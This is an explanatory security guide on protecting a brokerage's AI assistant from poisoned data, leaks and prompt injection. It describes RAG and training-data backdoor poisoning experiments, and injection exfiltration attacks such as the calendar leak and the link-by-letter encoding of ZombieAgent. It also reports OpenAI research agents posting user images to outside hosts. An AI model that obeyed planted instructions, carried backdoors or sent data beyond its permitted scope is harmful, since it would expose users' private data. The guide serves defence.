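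The label on a page can include a grade for reliability, since a financial newspaper is more credible than an anonymous comment. The assistant uses this grade to decide whether to write "the company has stopped its dividend" or "one site reports that the company has stopped its dividend". Whatever the grade, the assistant should not follow instructions on the page, because an attacker can break into a good newspaper's website too.

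The brokerage can also reduce how many people can add text to the context window. The retrieval service can extract the article and drop the comments and adverts. The account lookup can leave out the payment reference unless the customer asks about a particular transfer.

Data has to keep its trust label when it is rewritten, which is when labels tend to get lost. OWASP's *Runtime conventional security threats* gives the example of a customer-support system in which several AI agents share a document store. Someone submits a support request containing an invented returns policy, an agent saves a summary of the request, and other agents quote the policy to other customers until somebody finds the entry. The summary looks like in-house text because an in-house program wrote it, so a summary should have the lowest trust level of any of its sources.

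For data gathered from the open web, NSA suggests relying on agreement between many sites, because judgements about which domains to trust are ad hoc. For news, such agreement can be misleading, because ten sites may have reprinted one false press release. The early search chatbots that cited one another's mistakes would also have appeared to agree. For the dividend story, one announcement that the company filed with the exchange is stronger evidence than the ten reprints.

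### Planted text in a document store

Experiments suggest that a few false texts can make a retrieval system give wrong answers, even when its collection holds millions of texts. In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) tested three public collections of between 2.7 million and 8.8 million texts. They chose a wrong answer to each of 100 factual questions and added five texts per question that supported it. The simulated attacker could neither read the collection nor query the model. With Google's PaLM 2, a model from 2023, the system gave the chosen wrong answer to 97%, 99% and 91% of the questions across the three collections.

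The millions of genuine texts gave almost no protection because the model reads only the texts that the search returns, which was five in this set-up. A planted text has to resemble the question closely enough to be among those five, and it has to support the wrong answer. On the smallest collection, 96% of the texts that the search returned were planted.

None of these texts needed to contain an instruction, so filters that look for injected commands don't detect a passage that only states something false. Zou and colleagues mention a false report of a company's bankruptcy as one possible use. They tried several defences, including paraphrasing and a test for statistically unusual wording, and found them insufficient.

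Capping how many of the returned texts can come from one publisher would make it harder for an attacker to fill all five places, but one place may be enough. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) limits the attacker to a single planted text per question and still reports better results than earlier attacks. *RevPRAG* (2024) instead looks for signs of poisoning in the model's activations, the internal values it computes while producing an answer, but a brokerage that rents its model through an API usually can't see those values.

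These experiments assume that the attacker can get text into the collection. Whether that is realistic depends on the rules for admitting text. Strangers can't add to the brokerage's own documents without an insider's help or a flaw in the upload process, but they can add to the news collection if any publisher on the list accepts contributed articles. The brokerage should therefore keep the two collections apart and answer questions about its own fees and policies only from its own documents.

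### Poisoned training data

Live data can also end up in a training set. Experiments on this risk have studied backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that appear only when the input contains a particular trigger. Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control some percentage of the training data to plant one, which would have made large models safer because they train on much more data.

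*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested the assumption by training 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up the weights). Larger models generally trained on more clean text. The researchers mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents meant to teach the model to produce gibberish after the trigger. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250, even though these made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training text.

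The pattern also held in fine-tuning, the shorter training that adapts a finished model to a task. In this case, the backdoor made a model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise have refused. The attack needed about as many poisoned examples with 100,000 clean examples as with 1,000.

This finding undercuts the NSA's suggestion, made five months earlier, that developers could add enough clean data to outnumber a small number of poisoned examples. Souly and colleagues found that this dilution did not work, although further training on clean data alone, after the poisoning, slowly weakened the backdoor. They did not test whether backdoors survive the safety training that commercial models go through, and 13 billion parameters is small for a commercial model, so the result does not show that 250 poisoned examples could corrupt a leading model.

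The brokerage should therefore set limits on training data as a number of documents rather than as a percentage. A rule that keeps outside text below 0.1% of the training set would still admit almost a thousand documents in a set of a million. A limit of 20 documents per customer or publisher would be more useful, provided that one person can't open many accounts. It would be safer still to keep live data out of training and rely on retrieval, because the brokerage can at least delete documents from a document store.

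### Content that changes after approval

Many large image datasets are lists of web addresses with captions. The curator checks the images once and publishes the list, and later users download the images again. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) pointed out that the domains may have changed owners by then. They calculated that $60 a year would have bought enough lapsed domains to control 0.01% of the images in the LAION-400M dataset, or about 40,000 images. They bought a few such domains, served no images from them, and counted more than 800 downloads in six months that an attacker could have poisoned. They also looked for signs that anyone had already done this and found none.

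Wikipedia's editors revert most vandalism quickly, but the snapshots that developers train on follow a predictable schedule. An attacker can therefore edit an article just before it is copied, leaving editors no time to revert the change. Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could get false text into 6.5% of English articles this way, ignoring the edit limits and bans that would hinder the attack in practice.

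Publishing a hash with each address in an image list lets downloaders reject any image that has changed since it was listed, and six of the datasets adopted this method. However, it also rejects images with harmless changes, such as resizing or re-encoding. Of 2.9 million images from a 2018 dataset that were still online in 2023, only 1.1 million matched the original. Delaying a Wikipedia snapshot gives reviewers more time to catch bad edits. They catch 50% within five minutes and 90% within a day.

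This research is about training data, but the brokerage's news search has the same gap between approval and use. Hashes can't close the gap there, because news pages are supposed to change and have no approved original to compare against. The brokerage therefore has to run its validation on every fetch. It should also check monthly that each publisher on the list still owns its domain, and suspend any that don't.

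### Software needs approval too

The assistant depends on software packages that other people write, which can do far more damage than a news page because they run with the assistant's access. LiteLLM is a widely used package that connects applications to models from many providers. In March 2026 attackers published two versions of it that stole passwords and keys from the machines that installed them.

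Attackers compromised the Python package LiteLLM through a security scanner. According to JFrog's *Popular litellm Python package is the latest victim*, LiteLLM's build system fetched the newest version of the scanner, Trivy, every time it ran, without fixing the version or checking its hash. When the attackers released a malicious version of Trivy, the build system installed it, and they obtained the key for publishing LiteLLM. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) explains that they then uploaded their own versions of the package directly to PyPI, the main public registry of Python packages, bypassing the normal release process.

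Accounts of the scale differ. Help Net Security gives three hours and nearly 47,000 downloads, while LiteLLM puts the exposure at about 40 minutes. Willison (2026) traces the download figure to an analysis that covered only 46 minutes. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) measures 2 hours 32 minutes from upload to quarantine and counts more than 119,000 downloads, and since PyPI runs the registry, its figures are probably the best. (A download isn't a victim, as one build server may fetch the same package many times a day.)

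Users of LiteLLM's official Docker image, which bundles the program with everything it needs, were unaffected because the image fixes the version of each package. The analysis that Willison cites found that 88% of 2,337 packages that depend on LiteLLM had not fixed its version in a way that would have kept the malicious ones out, so their developers had in effect approved new versions in advance.

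The package postmark-mcp shows the risk of trusting software because of its record. It was a connector built on the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of linking models to tools. Help Net Security reports that its maker released fifteen clean versions and then added a single line that sent data out. Each clean release would have made a buyer who relied on the package's record more confident. Approving each version separately would have kept the buyer on a clean one until somebody read the change, and one new line is easy to spot when a reviewer sees only the difference from the previous version.

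So the brokerage should approve individual versions of packages rather than packages as a whole. It can list the exact version and hash of every approved package in a lock file, and its build server should install nothing else. PyPI also recommends waiting before installing anything new, for example for three days. The malicious LiteLLM versions, and those from a similar attack on a package called telnyx, were in quarantine within four hours of upload, so a three-day wait would have been more than long enough. Waiting also delays real security fixes, so those need a faster route. Approving each version takes work too. Help Net Security mentions seven AI agent projects that release updates daily or more often, and no brokerage will review those one by one. It can review a batch each month and skip the versions in between.

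A second incident showed that a valid signature does not guarantee that software is safe. After March, LiteLLM rebuilt its release process, isolated the parts from one another and began signing its Docker images. LiteLLM later acknowledged that on 21 October 2026 its own pipeline built, signed and published another malicious version. A customer who checked the signature would have found it valid. Reading the public source code would not have helped either. According to OSV's *MAL-2026-2144* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws, the malicious files were never in that code, and someone had added them when the package was built or uploaded.

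Comparing the published package with its source code would have revealed three extra files. LiteLLM had checked its older releases this way after the March attack. The waiting period would also have worked, since LiteLLM withdrew the version the same day. Waiting requires no skill from the buyer, but it depends on somebody else installing or scanning the package first and reporting the problem.

The model is also a component. NSA advises buyers to ask the model's developer for assurance that the training data contained no known compromised material, and to be cautious if they don't get it. A firm that rents a model can't hash the weights, but it can ask for a contract that fixes the version, and require a new approval whenever the version changes.

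### Records for tracing and removing bad data

Some bad data will pass every check, so the brokerage must be able to find it later. Suppose an approved publisher issues the false dividend report on Monday and retracts it on Thursday. By then the text may be in a stored page, several passages in the search index, a summary, and notes from earlier conversations. Customers may also have acted on it.

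For every item written to a store that the assistant reads, OWASP recommends recording the source, the person or program that wrote it, the time, and the part of the store it went into. The brokerage should also record the item's licence, the checks it passed, its trust label, the identifiers of everything derived from it, and a hash of its content. The hash shows which version of the page the assistant read, since the publisher may have edited it by Thursday. The log entry for each answer should list the items that were in the context window. The brokerage can then use these records and logs to trace the retracted page to every copy and every customer who received an answer based on it.

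NSA wants these records kept in a signed, append-only ledger. Programs can add entries, but nobody can rewrite existing ones unnoticed. Each lasting change to a piece of data becomes a new entry. The data itself can still be deleted, because its content sits in an ordinary store and the ledger only has to keep the hash and the description.

When the brokerage deletes a page, it also has to delete the page's entries in the search index, including the embeddings. OWASP cites research that recovered 50% to 70% of a text's words from its embeddings. If the page has gone into a training set, the record should list the model versions trained on it so that the brokerage knows which ones to retrain. The brokerage can test this process twice a year by choosing a stored page at random and timing how long it takes to find and remove every trace of it.

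### Drift or attack?

Data also changes through no one's fault. Drift is a change over time in the statistical properties of the data a system receives, so that the data no longer resembles what the developers trained or tested the model on. According to an NSA rule of thumb, gradual changes suggest drift, while abrupt, dramatic ones suggest an attack.

The rule can mistake an honest error for an attack, and it can miss a real attack. One of its own examples of drift is a supplier that switches from miles to kilometres, which is an abrupt change. Similarly, if the brokerage's vendor mistakenly started quoting shares in pence instead of pounds, every price would rise a hundredfold overnight. A backdoor may not change anything that a monitor measures, because the model behaves normally until the trigger appears. A sudden change is a good reason to quarantine data, but it doesn't reliably show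 who caused it. The brokerage should hold back the prices and call the vendor whatever the cause.

### The assistant's three sources

The price feed, the news pages and the customers' emails do very differently on the four checks.

| Source | Identity | Unaltered | Permitted use | Fit for purpose | How the assistant may use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price feed | Pass: vendor's certificate and key | Pass: signed messages | Pass for quoting prices; fail for training | Pass for format, currency and range; small errors remain | As fact, with the time of the price |
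| News pages | Pass for the publisher; unknown for some of the text | Pass in transit; no approved original to compare with | Depends on each publisher's licence | Partial: software can check the date and format, not the truth | As an attributed report, labelled untrusted |
| Customers' emails | Fail for the writer | Partial: some mail providers sign messages | Pass for answering the email; fail for training | Partial: software can check the format and attachments, not the claims | To draft a general reply, labelled untrusted |

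Only the price feed comes close to passing every check, largely because so few people can write to it. Its remaining weakness is that the signature on an old price stays valid, so a system that handles streams has to check the data's age separately.

The news page passes the identity check in the table, but this only tells the brokerage which publisher is responsible for the article, not whether the article is true. The brokerage can still use the page, because an assistant that reports what a newspaper wrote and names the newspaper is useful even when the newspaper is wrong. The assistant should not prepare a sale based on the article alone.

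Customer emails meet the approval requirements least well, but the brokerage can't drop them because customers will keep writing. Some mail providers sign outgoing messages. The signature shows that the message came through that provider and that nobody altered the signed parts on the way, but not that the customer sent it. When a customer emails to ask for a sale, the brokerage should reply asking them to log in and place the order there.

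## Limiting what the model can reach and reveal

The account database is an approved source for the context window, but it holds most of the data a thief would want. The brokerage therefore also has to decide whose records may enter the context window and where its contents may go afterwards.

Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) says developers should assume that a model may display to its users anything it can access. Instructing the model to keep a document confidential does not reliably protect it, because the instruction is only more text in the same window as the document. SC Media's *Leaky chatbots* describes an analysis in which some custom versions of ChatGPT revealed their instructions and the files uploaded to them when users asked in the right way. Training can make a model refuse more often, but a user can keep rewording the question and needs only one version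 to work.

So the limit has to apply to what the model can access. The brokerage's requirement on the account service already does this by keeping other customers' holdings out of the context window. The owner should check every other item the model could read, and any that the firm would not want in a reply has to stay out too.

### Searching only what the user may read

Suppose the brokerage gives its employees a version of the assistant that searches internal documents. The search ranks passages by how closely they match the question and places the top five in the context window. The software can apply the employee's permissions before or after the ranking.

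Filtering out restricted passages after the search works badly. If an employee asks about redundancies and four of the top five passages come from a confidential board paper, only one is left after filtering, even if the employee is allowed to read dozens of passages that ranked just below. The employee can also guess from the short list that restricted documents on redundancies exist. Before the filter runs, the restricted text may also have passed through a second model that re-ranks results, and into that model's logs.

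In permission-aware retrieval, the software identifies the employee from the login, never from the conversation, and looks up which documents that person may open. It then ranks only passages from those documents, so every passage in the index must carry its document's permissions. A stored summary of several documents should be open only to people who may read all of them.

Copied permissions go out of date. If the index refreshes its copy each night, an employee who leaves the compliance team at noon can still search compliance files until that night's refresh. The software should therefore check the user's permission to read the five chosen passages in the original document system before passing them to the model, and withhold them if that system doesn't respond.

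No filter can correct permissions that were set wrongly. Many firms have a salary spreadsheet that everyone can open because someone chose the wrong sharing option years ago. It stayed private because nobody knew where it was, but a good search tool can find it. The brokerage should review its widely shared files before it switches the search on. In a group chat, everyone reads the answer, so the search should cover only documents that all the members may open.

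### The confused deputy

Permission filters on a document search don't help if the assistant calls other services through an account that can read everything. This is called the confused deputy problem, in which a program misuses its own authority at the request of someone with less. Norm Hardy gave the classic example in 1988. A compiler had permission to write to the folder that held a computer's billing records. A user who could not write to the billing file told the compiler to save its output under that file's name, and the compiler overwrote the bills. It could not distinguish its own authority from the user's.

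An assistant with a powerful service account is in the same position. If it can look up any customer, it may retrieve another person's record when a customer types that person's account number or when an email it reads contains hidden instructions.

The brokerage can fix this by having the assistant act with the customer's rights. When the customer logs in, the brokerage's identity service issues a token, a signed piece of data that identifies the customer and the assistant, specifies the permitted action and expires after ten minutes. Ordinary software attaches the token to each request, and the model never sees it. The account service checks the signature, takes the customer's identity from the token and rejects any request from the model for another customer's account. OAuth, a widely used family of standards for delegated access, supports tokens of this kind.

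Delegation protects customers from one another, but the assistant can still be a confused deputy that misuses its own user's rights. In EchoLeak, Copilot used only the employee's rights, but it used them on behalf of an outside attacker. Narrow tokens reduce this danger, because a token for reading holdings can't place an order. Overnight jobs are harder, since no customer is logged in to delegate access. If the brokerage wants the assistant to prepare a market summary at 3 a.m., it should create a separate account for that job that can only read prices.

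### Keys, passwords and spare personal data

A model can use a service that requires a key without seeing the key. The model outputs a request, such as one to look up holdings, and the software that carries out the request can add the key. This keeps the key out of the context window, where an injected instruction could reach it. Keys also enter the window by accident, through error messages, configuration files and text that customers paste, so the software should scan everything entering the window for known key formats. Network Security Magazine's *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* recommends this kind of scrubbing but warns that it misses sensitive data that doesn't look like a key, which would include a sentence like "My mother's maiden name is Harris."

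The same approach reduces the personal data that reaches the model. If a customer asks how many shares they own in one company, the account lookup can return that number without the customer's address, tax number and other holdings. If the customer asks for a total, the database can calculate it and return only the result. Software can replace the customer's name with "customer A" before the text reaches the model and restore it in the reply.

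Redaction has limits, because a person can be recognisable from what remains. For example, a customer who holds 31% of a small listed company can be identified without a name. Redaction can also make a later leak harder to deal with, as OpenAI found when its agents posted users' images online.

### A leak without an attacker

On 25 September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had posted ChatGPT users' images on public image-hosting sites. In *OpenAI agents posted user images online, disclose dozens of third party incidents*, Mills (2026) places this among dozens of incidents involving outside organisations. In a statement quoted in PetaPixel's *OpenAI Says Agents Leaked 53 Private Images From ChatGPT Users* (2026), OpenAI counted "53 instances to date" and acknowledged that "This is not an appropriate use of this data."

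Gulf News' *OpenAI agents leaked 53 ChatGPT-user images onto the internet* describes how images that users had uploaded to ChatGPT ended up online. OpenAI removed names, contact details and metadata from some consumer data and made it available for training and evaluating models. Agents in its research environment then sent some of this data to outside services while carrying out tasks. No outside attacker was involved. The links were unlisted, so they didn't appear in public listings, but anyone with the address could open them. OpenAI had most of the images removed.

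The anonymising step did not stop the images from getting out. It also left OpenAI unable to warn the people affected, because its technical approach and privacy policy prevented it from linking the images back to them. A firm that strips identities from data should decide beforehand whether it will need to contact the people concerned. It could keep the table that matches codes to names in a separate system that no agent can reach, though this creates another data store to protect.

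A network rule would have addressed the leak more directly. If software lets the environment that holds users' data connect only to a short list of addresses that includes no image hosts, an upload to an image host fails whatever the agent was trying to do.

### Keeping customers apart

One customer's data can also leak to another through the brokerage's own system. Caches, which store recent results so that software can reuse them, are a common cause. In March 2023, a bug in a caching library let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations.

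A generative system can reveal one customer's data to another by reusing answers. To save money, a developer may store answers and reuse them when a similar question arrives. If two customers of a brokerage ask "How did my shares do today?", the second gets the first one's answer. The brokerage should reuse answers across customers only if they draw entirely on public data, and should store every other answer under the identity of the customer who asked.

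Model providers also store the processed form of recent prompts so that new prompts with the same opening run faster. If customers share this cache, an unusually fast response can reveal that someone else recently sent the same opening text. Giving each firm a separate cache prevents one firm from detecting another's prompts this way.

Ordinary software should use the customer's login to select their memory store before the model reads anything. Encrypting each store with a different key adds a second barrier, because a query that reaches the wrong store then returns unreadable data. The system should delete a session's working files when the session ends.

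The companies that host models have the same problem on a larger scale. TechTarget's *Wiz researchers hacked into leading AI infrastructure providers* (2024) reports that researchers at the security firm Wiz uploaded malicious models to Hugging Face, Replicate and SAP AI Core, escaped the environments assigned to them, and reached other customers' data at all three. The providers fixed the flaws. Many hosts separated customers with containers, which run programs apart but on a shared operating system, and Wiz concluded that containers alone are too weak a barrier. The findings are two years old, but a buyer can still ask how a host separates its customers. Separate virtual machines isolate customers better than containers do, and a dedicated machine is more secure still but costs more.

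### The output channels people forget

In January 2026 the security firm Miggo described a flaw in Google's Gemini assistant that leaked private data through a calendar. An outsider sent the victim an invitation with instructions hidden in its description. When the victim later asked Gemini about their schedule, Gemini read the invitation along with the day's other events. It then created a new event with a summary of the victim's private meetings in the description. In many workplace set-ups the outsider could open that event. Google has since fixed the flaw.

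Controls on images and links, which matter in a case like EchoLeak, would not have helped here because the data did not leave through a web address. Any record that the assistant can write and a stranger can read is an output channel, even when nobody thinks of writing it as sending a message.

Logs and analytics are easy to overlook because they are part of the infrastructure. Cybernews' *Millions could be exposed as AI chatbots spill data* describes an unsecured server that exposed 116 gigabytes of live logs from Vyro AI, a maker of chatbot and image apps. The logs contained users' prompts and the access tokens that keep users logged in, so anyone who found the server could have read conversations and taken over accounts. Analytics suppliers receive less data, but it can still identify customers. Shrivastava (2025) reports in *OpenAI API's analytics provider faces data breach* that an attacker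 broke into the supplier Mixpanel and took the names, email addresses and approximate locations of some OpenAI API customers. The data included no prompts because OpenAI used Mixpanel only for analytics on the web pages of its API product.

| Output channel | Who can read it | The brokerage's limit |
|---|---|---|
| Links, images and automatic link previews | Whoever runs the server at that address | Load no remote images or previews; link only to approved sites |
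| Search queries and other tool calls | The company that runs the tool | Send no names, account numbers or holdings |
| Calendar events, shared files and support tickets | Everyone with access to the record | Write only to records that the customer alone can open |
| Logs and error reports | Engineers, log suppliers, anyone who finds an open server | Record which items the model read, not their contents |
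| Analytics | The analytics company | Send counts of events only |
| Memory and stored summaries | Users of later sessions | Keep one store per customer |
| The prompt itself | The model provider and any company it passes the prompt to | Send less, and test where it goes |

Limiting what logs hold involves a trade-off, because investigators need to know what the model read and can find out most easily from a log of the full text. A log of item numbers is almost as useful while the items still exist, and a thief who copies it gets much less.

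### How much can a restricted channel leak?

When blocking a channel completely is impractical, designers restrict the model to a fixed set of outputs, such as "yes" and "no" or a list of links. This limits how much information the model can leak, and the designer can calculate that limit.

An observer who sees which of N permitted outputs the model chose can distinguish at most N possible secrets. After k choices, the observer can distinguish at most N^k, because there are N^k possible sequences of outputs. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely, so a single choice reveals at most log₂ N bits and k choices reveal at most k × log₂ N bits.

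An assistant that can answer only "yes" or "no" can still reveal a six-digit security code in 20 answers, and an ordinary conversation may contain that many. The code has a million possible values. The first answer tells the observer whether it is below 500,000, and each later answer halves the range that remains. Because each answer carries at most one bit, 19 answers can distinguish only 524,288 codes, too few to identify every code, while 20 can distinguish 1,048,576.

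The ceiling also helps when only part of a secret leaks. A leak of b bits multiplies an observer's chance of guessing the secret in one attempt by at most 2^b. Ten yes-or-no answers could raise the chance of guessing the code from one in a million to about one in a thousand. If the code changes after every five answers, the chance stays below one in 30,000.

ZombieAgent, an attack on ChatGPT that the security firm Radware described in January 2026, used a restricted channel of this kind. OpenAI had already stopped ChatGPT from altering the web addresses it was given, so the model could no longer attach stolen text to a link. Radware instead supplied 37 fixed links, one for each letter and digit and one for the space, and had the model open them in the order that spelled out the data. Each request revealed one character, or about 5.2 bits (log₂ 37), so a 20-character name took 20 requests.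 OpenAI fixed the flaw before Radware published the attack.

An attacker can leak data in fewer requests than it takes to spell it out. Sending a six-digit number takes six requests if each link stands for one character, but four are enough, since a choice of 37 links per request gives 37⁴, or about 1.9 million, possible sequences. A limit on requests should therefore be based on the most information each request can carry, not on the encoding that one attacker used.

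Willison (2026) reports a similar July 2026 attack on Anthropic's Claude. A web page offered what looked like an alphabetical directory of user profiles, and the links Claude followed revealed the user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic then stopped the web-fetching tool from following links found in pages it had fetched, which blocks this route however the attacker words the page.

The brokerage already lets the assistant open only addresses that come from trusted sources. The sources must be trusted because both of these attacks would have worked even if the model had been banned from composing addresses. The attacker also has to be able to see which link the model opened. If every permitted link leads to an established newspaper, the model's choice of link still carries information, but that information goes to the newspaper's server rather than to the attacker.

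### What the calculation leaves out

The ceiling counts only the outputs that the designer listed, and an observer may see more. Letting the model open no link at all adds little, because it raises the number of choices only from 37 to 38. But if the model can open a link in any second of a given minute, and the observer can see which second, the timing carries log₂ 60, or 5.9 bits, which is more than the choice of link. Together the two choices carry about 11.1 bits, more than double the designer's figure.

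Message length can also reveal information about a reply. Most assistants send a reply in small pieces as the model produces it, and encryption hides the words but not necessarily the size of each piece. Cloudflare's *Mitigating a token-length side-channel attack in our AI products* describes work by researchers at Ben Gurion University, who used packet sizes to infer the length of each token and a language model to guess the text. In ideal conditions, they could reconstruct 29% of replies and infer the topic of 55%. The eavesdropper needed access to the network traffic and could not check which guesses were right. Padding the pieces hides the token lengths. Similarly, sending requests at fixed intervals limits timing signals.

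The number of bits leaked also doesn't measure harm. Whether a well-known politician owns shares in an arms company is a single bit, but a newspaper would pay for it. Short secrets like this are safe only if no bits leak. The limit on leaked bits is most useful for long secrets such as keys and codes, because an attacker with half the bits still has nothing usable.

The brokerage can prevent its news searches from leaking any customer information. At present, ordinary software blocks searches once a customer's account enters the context window. Restricting queries to company names from a list of 2,000 would reduce the leak to about 11 bits per query, but a single query might still show which company the customer owns. The brokerage could instead download news about all 2,000 companies every ten minutes and let the assistant search that copy. The outgoing requests would then be the same whatever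 customers asked, so they would contain no information about them. The news would be up to ten minutes old, and the brokerage would pay to download many articles that no one reads.

### Two million fake secrets

None of this limits what the model's provider can see, because the provider receives the whole prompt. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026), published in November, reports the results of an experiment on what happens to prompts after they leave the customer. Between July and November, HD Moore, chief research officer at the security firm Dragos, and his team sent nearly two million prompts to AI services.

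Each prompt contained canary secrets, which are fake secrets whose later use reveals a leak. KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers* reports that these secrets included unique web links and working keys to empty Amazon Web Services (AWS) accounts, with every use logged. Because each secret appeared in only one prompt, any use of it identified the prompt, the model, the route and the privacy setting. UA.News' *Study finds secret leaks in AI service chains* reports that the team also sent identical requests to the same model through different resellers to see which routes led to theft. The team traced about two thousand routes, several hundred of which included a system it couldn't identify.

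The most serious finding was that attackers were stealing prompts at three hosting companies, none of which knew until Dragos told them. In the largest case, attackers took a couple of hundred AWS keys, including every key sent to one provider during a few short windows in late October. They tested some within hours and made tens of thousands of requests with them. Some of the stolen keys came from prompts that the provider had rejected before any model ran, so Dragos infers that the attackers were copying requests as they arrived. If so, deleting prompts after processing could not have protected the keys.

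Data also leaked without a break-in when some resellers on an open marketplace offered models at the lowest price and logged the prompts. In one case, a person on a home connection in France took passwords from two prompts and tried to log in remotely as a server's administrator, typing each attempt by hand.

The third finding concerns "zero data retention", a setting under which a provider is not supposed to store prompts or replies. An unnamed Chinese AI laboratory opened the links in more than half of the prompts sent to its models, including about two-thirds of those marked for zero retention or no data collection. An opened link is weak evidence of storage, since an automatic scanner could open it without storing anything. Much stronger evidence came from one prompt, whose link someone posted in a workplace chat 24 days after the team sent it. Six devices in Beijing and Shanghai opened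 the link. Dragos had given the provider only the first eight characters of that link, so whoever posted it must have had a stored copy.

Techno-Science's *Secrets entrusted to AI exploited by strangers* cautions that the experiment doesn't show that all providers disclose conversations or give a rate for the industry. Dragos's count of thefts is a minimum, though, because a canary can't detect a thief who reads a prompt without using its contents. Real customers' prompts passed through the same systems, and Cybernews' *AI routers are leaking your passwords. Here's the proof* reports that attackers almost certainly copied those too.

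### What a provider's promise covers

OpenRouter, a gateway that passes customers' requests to many model hosts, removed three hosts after the experiment and withdrew zero-retention status from 125 endpoints (the addresses at which hosts offer particular models). ENTER.CO's *OpenRouter expulsa a tres proveedores de IA por filtrar prompts* names the three as Together AI, Phala and Novita. Network Security Magazine reported that neither OpenRouter nor Dragos had named them, although all three had published disclosures. They may not be the three that Dragos found breached, since Novita's account describes a mistake, not a theft.

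Each of the three explanations reported by ENTER.CO calls for a different contract clause. At Together AI, a coding agent exposed a credential that let an outsider download stored prompts from June and July. A strict limit on storage would have left less to download. At Phala, an attacker compromised a server that was processing requests, so a storage limit would have done little. Quick notice of the breach would at least have let customers change their keys. Novita sent some requests to MiniMax, the model's developer, from May to November because of a routing error. Moore notes that a privacy flag binds only the first service that receives a request. A contract naming every company allowed to receive a prompt would have made the routing error a clear breach, though only a test would have revealed it.

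Zero retention is still worth having when the provider honours it. In 2025 a US court overrode OpenAI's usual 30-day deletion by ordering it to keep consumer and API data indefinitely for a lawsuit brought by The New York Times. According to OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025), the order did not affect API customers with zero-retention agreements, because OpenAI had stored none of their data. The obligation to keep new data ended that September.

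The buyer has to check what each privacy promise covers. Business Standard's *AI firms sharpen privacy pitch as enterprises demand control over data* notes that a provider that never trains on data can still hold it in temporary logs, caches and abuse-monitoring systems. In August 2026 Anthropic required 30 days' retention for certain models, for safety monitoring. Those models would not meet Singapore's 24-hour limit for sensitive government data. A gateway adds its own data policy to the provider's. Ramp's *Router*, for example, records prompts and replies by default and keeps them for a year, and switching the recording off doesn't delete what it has already stored.

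The brokerage's contract should therefore list every company that may receive a prompt, set one retention period for all copies, including logs and caches, and require notice of a breach within a day. It should also let the brokerage test for leaks with canaries, which here are decoy keys to an empty account. The brokerage can include a decoy key in a few prompts each week and treat any use of it as an incident. A week in which nobody uses the key is only weak evidence that nothing leaked, because some leaks go undetected, as do some of the incidents that Dragos counts.

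A small brokerage could avoid sending data to a provider by running the model on its own machines, but it may not be able to justify the cost. If it does use a provider, it should apply the BSI's assumption to the provider as well and send only data whose exposure it could tolerate. A thief who copies a prompt about "customer A", who owns 200 shares, learns very little. This protection is weakest for what customers type themselves, because software can replace the name in an account record more reliably than a name, a diagnosis or a divorce that a customer mentions in passing.

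## Keeping untrusted data from steering decisions and actions

The brokerage's assistant can misuse even limited access. A stranger's email or news page could lead it to send the wrong reply or prepare the wrong order without exceeding those limits.

Developers defend against instructions in fetched data by making the model better at resisting them or by having ordinary software decide which actions the data may influence.

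### Making the model resist

Training on an instruction hierarchy teaches a model to give the system prompt priority over outside text. Developers train the model on examples where fetched text contradicts the system prompt, adjusting its weights until it usually follows the prompt. In *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (2025), further training of a small Llama model cut the attack success rate, the share of attacks that achieved the attacker's goal, from 4.2% to 0.9%. The test used the easiest tasks in AgentDojo, a public benchmark that plants attacks in the data an agent reads. The model also completed 32% of its users' tasks while under attack, up from 25%. Newer models have improved further. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) cites OpenAI's report that GPT-5.6 Sol had a sixth as many prompt-injection failures as a production model from four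 months earlier.

Marking makes it clearer to the model where each piece of text came from. The software can put fetched text between special tags, insert a marker throughout it, or encode it. *A2AS* (Neelou, Novikov and colleagues, 2025) proposes adding a hash to the tags so that software can check that nobody has altered the text, but the model still has to handle the text as the tags indicate. Structured queries combine marking with training that teaches the model to follow only instructions in a set format.

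Detectors are separate classifiers that read incoming text and block anything that looks like an injection. They add delay and get worse over time unless someone keeps training them on new attacks. Training the main model to resist injections also has to be repeated as new attacks appear, and a firm that rents its model can't do that training.

All of these methods rely on a model to judge text that an attacker can keep rewording. If a detector misses 1% of malicious emails and each email is an independent attempt, an attacker who sends 100 emails has a 63% chance of getting at least one through. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, calls 99% a failing grade in application security for this reason. Published scores can also overstate how well a defence works. Wang and colleagues found that 14 of 37 papers on attacks used automated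 search to find wording that works, while defences were mostly tested against attacks written by hand.

The brokerage should still choose a model that resists injections, because fewer will then reach its other defences. But it shouldn't rely on that resistance when deciding what the assistant may do.

### Labels for secrecy and trust

The alternative is to label every piece of data and have ordinary software check the labels before each action. This is called information-flow control, and its two basic rules date from the 1970s. Bell and LaPadula's rule protects confidentiality by preventing information from flowing to anyone who isn't authorised to receive it. Biba's rule protects integrity by preventing low-trust data from influencing anything that requires higher trust.

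A confidentiality label can list who may read the data, and an integrity label can mark the data as trusted or untrusted. When software combines two pieces of data, the result gets the stricter label of each kind, a rule the brokerage already follows for summaries. In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) write the readers of the result as R₁ ∩ R₂, the people who appear on both lists. If customer A and the compliance team may read one record, and customer B and the compliance team may read another, only the compliance team may read a summary of both.

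Nobody can tell exactly which parts of the context window a model used for an answer, so the answer gets the combined label of everything in the window. One untrusted email therefore makes every later output untrusted, which engineers call tainting the context.

The software checks the labels when the model requests a tool call, and applies two rules:

- An action with consequences, such as placing an order, may go ahead only if the decision to take it rests on trusted data.
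- Data may go out only if everyone who will receive it is on its list of readers.

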